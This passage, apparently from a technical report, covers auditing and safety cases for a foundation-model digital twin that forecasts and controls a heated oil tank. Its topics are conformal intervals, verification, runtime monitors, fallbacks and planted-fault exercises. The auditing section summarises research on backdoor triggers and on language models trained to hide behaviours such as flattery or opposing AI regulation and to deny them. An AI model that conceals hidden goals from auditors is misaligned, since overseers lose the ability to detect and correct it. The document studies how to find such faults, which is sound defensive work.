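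*Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares exchangeability to a stable process under control. Fouling ends that stability. A twin that has learned T = 20 + Q/2 will go on reporting 50 °C, plus or minus 1.2, while the tank heats to 80 °C. Coverage can drop severely. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), a study of kidney disease, prediction sets that should have contained the right answer for 90% of patients did so for only 22% to 25% of those in a second dataset.

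Even without a shift, the 99% coverage is an average over all conditions. Fouled readings make up only 0.07% of the tank's year, so the intervals could miss all of them and still meet the target. The engineer could calibrate on fouled records alone, but a 99% interval needs at least 99 independent records. With three episodes, the highest level she can guarantee is 75%.

Researchers have proposed corrections for some kinds of shift. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (2026) covers cases such as a new operating regime that changes the pressures in a plant but not a sensor's response to a given pressure. Sensor ageing would break that assumption too. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, use an adaptive method that makes no assumption about the shift. After each forecast,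 it updates the permitted miss rate δₜ:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t).$$

Here δ is the target miss rate, γ sets the speed of adjustment, and e is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.005, one miss lowers the permitted rate from 1% to about 0.5%, and the interval widens to the 995th smallest error. After a second miss in a row, the required certainty is higher than 999 records can support, so the interval includes every temperature.

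The method's guarantee applies to the long-run average. For these settings, the formula that Lin and colleagues cite guarantees an observed miss rate within one percentage point of the target only after 19,900 forecasts. At one forecast a minute, that takes about two weeks, whereas the badly fouled tank overheats in 20 minutes.

### Stress tests and formal verification

Random trials rarely include the most dangerous conditions, so the engineer should also search for them. She could take ten values each of UA, heater power, starting temperature and thermometer error, and simulate all 10,000 combinations. At a tenth of a second per forecast, the twin would take about 17 minutes. She can then search more finely around the largest errors. She should also test the twin's sensitivity, for example by checking that at UA = 0.5 an extra kilowatt raises the final temperature by 2 °C.

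Any failure she finds this way counts against the twin. If she finds none, she still doesn't have a failure rate, because she chose the cases instead of sampling them from normal operation. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the related point that a failed search for a counterexample does not prove that none exists.

Formal verification aims to supply that proof. The engineer specifies a set of inputs and a property, such as "for every history within 1 °C of this one, the forecast stays below 120 °C", and a program tries to prove the property for the whole set. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) shows how the simplest method works, which is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and one layer computes x₁ + x₂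 and x₁ − x₂. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, the method returns a range from −4 to 4. The true sum is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2, but the method ignores the fact that the two results share their inputs.

Bounds that are too wide never cause the program to approve a false property, but they often cause it to return "unknown". More exact programs split the problem into cases until they reach a definite answer, but the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

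*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the networks on which research groups tested their verification programs that year. The largest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and some of the properties tested on it allowed only one pixel to vary. The vision transformers, which are closest in architecture to most foundation models, had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters because the benchmark's designers had shrunk them to make them easier to verify. SmolLM2-360M, the language model that issued commands in the reactor simulator, is almost 5,000 times as large as these transformers. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, puts the practical limit at roughly 10 million parameters, beyond which the programs run out of time or return bounds too loose to use.

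Memory is one obstacle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the weights between two graphics processors and cut peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks without changing the bounds. This reduction closes only a small part of the gap.

Engineers can already attempt proofs for small networks. One benchmark in the competition, from Collins Aerospace, uses networks with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters to estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. The properties to check include monotonicity, which for the tank would mean that raising the heater setting never lowers the forecast. A plant could ask for such a proof if a small network supplied the correction to its heat balance.

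For larger models, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) combines verification with interpretability by using a solver to check an explanation of part of a network. At GPT-2 scale, however, the solver verified a specially built replacement rather than the original model's mechanism. A proof about the replacement would support a safety case only if the plant ran the replacement.

### Runtime checks and a simpler controller

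Checks that run alongside the twin can catch failures that the audit missed. Ordinary software can reject forecasts that break conservation of energy and compare each one-minute forecast with the temperature a minute later. If the wall fouls suddenly and the twin doesn't account for it, the first forecast will be about 4 °C too low, and the temperature could fall outside the adaptive interval twice within two minutes. Longer forecasts give later warnings because software can't check a 20-minute forecast until 20 minutes have passed, and by then the oil may be too hot.

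Many monitors look for unfamiliar inputs, which aren't always unsafe. Lin and colleagues trained a controller to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the pole stayed up even though the motion became very unlike the training data. Their monitor therefore forecasts whether the system is about to break a stated safety limit. In simulations of cars avoiding obstacles, it detected most of the coming collisions in time but also raised some extra false alarms. On the tank, such a monitor should use a forecast from the heat balance, because a twin that doesn't account for fouling would also forecast that the oil stays below its limit.

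The plant also has to decide what happens when a check fails. The National Academies mention one response, "hold-last-good", which keeps the last output that passed. This could be disastrous for the tank, because holding the heater at 60 kW overheats a badly fouled tank. A thermostat that cuts the heater at 110 °C is a better fallback, and an engineer can check it by hand.

She should design it for the worst command the twin could give. At UA = 0.5 and 60 kW, the oil takes a little over 5 minutes to go from 110 to 120 °C. If the twin has set the heater to 90 kW, the same rise takes only 94 seconds.

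### Exercises with planted faults

If an auditor reports no hidden faults, the twin may have none or the auditor may have missed them. To test how well the auditors find faults, someone else can train a model with a known fault and ask them to find it.

Early exercises used image classifiers that gave a chosen wrong answer when a trigger appeared, such as a particular patch or picture style. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) tested nine tools that generate pictures of what a network responds to, and none helped people identify the trigger more than half the time. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) gives the highest success rate as 49% on questions with eight options, where random guessing would score 12.5%.

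*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the most extensive recent exercise, uses 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and further trained not to admit to it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

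The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without looking at activations, by having a second language model write the openings of many texts for the target model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2%. Tools that read or changed activations raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but on models with the stronger training against confession, the agent did slightly worse with them than with conversation alone. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, so a more capable investigator might do better.

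Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier auditing exercise in which three of four human teams found a language model's hidden objective.

These figures don't transfer directly to a twin, since none of the exercises used a model of a physical system. A plant can run its own exercise. A colleague could prepare 20 copies of the tank's twin, ten of them with a planted fault. One faulty copy might ignore the wall, another might treat the spare thermometer as a sign of fouling, and another might level off when UA falls below 1. Every copy should pass the plant's standard tests, or the exercise would be too easy. The auditors get the same access and time as in the real audit, and for each fault they report, they must state the wrong relationship and the conditions under which it matters. The plant should also count false alarms on the ten sound copies. If some auditors get the weights and others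 only queries, the results also show how much access to the weights helps.

Even auditors who find all ten planted faults could, by the same formula as before, be missing up to 26% of faults like these. The faults that training produces may also be harder to recognise, because people plant faults they can imagine.

### What internal evidence adds to testing

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examined behaviour that nobody had planted. An AI agent read a language model's answer and predicted whether a given change to the prompt would alter it. Three tools that describe activations, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve the agent's predictions for either of the two models tested, although the same kinds of tools had helped in exercises with planted faults. The tools' output often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never indicated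 that one led to the other.

The agent could not edit the prompt and run the model again, because that would have given it the answer. An engineer with access to the twin can do this, so she rarely needs an internal method to predict a test's result. Internal methods are more useful for suggesting tests she has not thought of.

In one of Sheshadri and colleagues' cases, the agent found a model's opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in 8 runs, because it saw features related to regulation and asked the model about AI policy. The model's answers revealed the opposition. With other tools, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. For another model, the autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, but the agent did not follow them up and missed the fault.

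An engineer can use a probe in the same way. If a UA probe on the tank's twin reads correctly from 2 down to 1 but returns 1 for every lower value, she should test the twin on tanks with heavier fouling. If the twin's forecast is well below the heat balance's, that forecast would be the evidence in the safety case.

Internal methods can also expose a shortcut. For example, attribution scores might show that an alarm depends on the spare thermometer. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, tests such suspicions in two stages. It first checks whether the model follows the suspicious cue in existing examples where the cue is present but the correct answer is different. It then constructs new examples for the cues that pass this check. For the tank, an auditor would search the records for cases where the wall was clean and the spare thermometer was fitted before constructing new cases.

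Attribution might help identify fragile conformal intervals. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes measuring how much of the total attribution falls on a single input. On its eight tasks, standard measures detected a shift every time but gave little indication of how far coverage would fall. The proposed measure has had only a few tests, so it can justify examining a twin more closely but not approving one.

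Auditors can also use these methods to compare model versions. If an update leaves the standard forecasts unchanged but alters the activations on fouled records, auditors should test the new version further on those records.

None of this supports a claim that the oil will stay below 120 °C. Finding UA in the activations doesn't limit the size of the forecast error, and steering shows an effect only under the conditions tried. Finding nothing suspicious is even weaker evidence, because auditors often miss planted faults. An internal finding can be enough to delay approval, but approval has to be based on tests, proofs where possible, and protection that doesn't depend on the twin.

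### Auditing the twin as an adviser

Suppose the twin estimates the temperature at which the oil would settle with the heater at 60 kW, and recommends cleaning the wall when the estimate exceeds 90 °C. A person decides whether to clean it, and a separate thermometer still sounds an alarm at 110 °C. The auditor might plan the audit as follows.

| Question | Test | Interpretability method | Result against approval | Uncertainty left |
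|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs drive the advice? | Change only the time of day, the shift log or the thermometer | Interventional Shapley values, to choose what to change first | The advice changes although the wall has not | Combinations of inputs that nobody tried |
| Does the twin track and use UA? | Compare simulated tanks with equal temperatures but different UA after a heater change | A linear probe for UA, then steering | The forecasts are the same for both tanks | Real fouling may produce different activations from simulated fouling |
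| What does it apply outside its data? | Leave out the heaviest fouling when fine-tuning a copy, then forecast it | Symbolic regression on the forecasts, to find where they depart from the heat balance | It advises cleaning only after UA has fallen below 0.75 | Effects that the heat balance also leaves out |
| Where does it stop being valid? | Measure interval coverage separately for each oil and level of fouling | The share of attribution on one input | Coverage falls and no check notices | Conditions missing from the records |
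| What has changed? | Replay a fixed set of histories through both versions | Differences in activations | The advice changes and nobody can explain why | Faults that both versions share |

The quadratic twin closely matches the heat balance for UA between 1 and 2. The heat balance reaches 90 °C when UA falls to 0.86, but the twin's estimate doesn't reach it until UA falls to 0.81, when the oil would settle at about 94 °C. The twin's advice comes slightly late but does no harm.

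The same twin's temperature prediction is 30 °C too low at UA = 0.5. The auditor could still approve it for advisory use while UA is above 0.8, provided that fouling develops slowly enough for someone to act on the advice and the separate alarm stays in place. If fouling can go from light to severe within an hour, she should refuse approval.

### Auditing the twin as a controller

Now suppose the twin sets the heater's power once a minute, anywhere from 0 to 90 kW. The audit has to support the claim that the oil never exceeds 120 °C. Recorded data can't show the effects of the twin's own commands, so the main tests run the twin together with a simulated tank.

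| Question | Test | Interpretability method | Result against approval | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs drive the commands? | Make one thermometer drift during a run | Interventional Shapley values, to find reliance on one sensor | A single faulty sensor takes the oil past its limit | Several faults at once |
| Does the twin track and use UA? | Foul the simulated wall during a run | A UA probe, then steering | The probe's reading falls but the heater stays up | A direction that works in one state may fail in another |
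| What does it apply outside its data? | Run 3,000 fouling episodes, some with UA as low as 0.4 | Symbolic regression on the commands, to compare them with the safe power, 100 × UA | The oil passes 120 °C in any run | Differences between the simulator and the tank |
| Where does it stop being valid? | Change the oil, jam the cooling valve, delay the data | Sparse autoencoder features, to suggest further conditions | The fallback takes over too late | Conditions that nobody simulated |
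| What has changed? | Repeat the same runs with the new version | A crosscoder or activation differences | Commands near the limit change without explanation | Faults that both versions share |

The quadratic twin fails here when the wall is badly fouled. Its forecast for 60 kW stays below the limit, so the twin leaves the heater on and the oil overheats.

Suppose another twin passes everything. If each episode lasts two hours and each command takes a tenth of a second to compute, 3,000 episodes need ten hours of computing. At three real episodes a year, the tank would take 1,000 years to produce as many. The claim therefore depends heavily on the simulator. To reduce that dependence, the National Academies recommend moving from a simulator to tests on the real control hardware, and then to shadow mode in the live plant, with acceptance criteria fixed in advance.

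An independent cut-off greatly reduces the number of trials needed even further. Suppose tests show that the twin lets the oil reach 110 °C in fewer than one episode in a thousand, and that the cut-off fails less than once in a thousand times it is needed. If the failures are independent, the oil overheats in fewer than one episode in a million. Showing that directly would take about 3 million trials, but the plant needs only 3,000 for the twin and 3,000 for the cut-off (at slightly lower confidence, because both bounds have to hold). This calculation is not valid if the cut-off and the twin share a thermometer, because one drifting sensor could then make both fail.

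On present evidence, the auditor should approve a foundation model as the tank's controller only with such a cut-off in place. She would then rely on the cut-off for safety, and on the twin mainly to avoid tripping it too often.

### When to repeat the audit

If the plant uses a tuner of the kind that Ali and colleagues propose, it should release each new version only after an audit. How much of the audit to repeat depends on what changed:

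1. **Any weights.** Repeat the behavioural tests, calibrate the intervals on fresh records, and start the count of failure-free trials again from zero. Retrain every probe before using it.
2. **The output layer only.** Findings about what the activations contain still hold. Everything about how the twin uses them needs repeating, along with the behavioural tests.
3. **The base model.** Repeat the whole audit, including the planted-fault exercise, because the auditors' record on the old model may not apply to the new one.
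4. **The tank.** A new oil, pump or thermometer can void the intervals even if every weight is the same. Update the simulator, then repeat the calibration and the stress tests.
5. **The use.** Moving from adviser to controller requires a new audit, however long the adviser has worked well.
6. **Nothing that anyone knows of.** If the intervals start to miss too often or the fallback takes over more than expected, return the twin to shadow mode until someone finds the reason.

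These rules work only if operators can tell when something has changed. The National Academies recommend keeping a record of the data, random seeds, code, hardware and software behind each version, with digital fingerprints for the datasets. A fingerprint of the weights would also let operators confirm that the approved version is running.

Frequent updates also increase the chance that an unreliable version passes the audit. A version that fails once in a thousand trials has a 5% chance of passing 3,000 of them by luck. If the plant submits 12 such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 46%. Reducing that chance to 5% would require about 5,500 trials without a failure for each version. The engineer should also draw new trials for every version, because a tuner that keeps adjusting the twin until it passes the same trials may only be fitting it to those trials.
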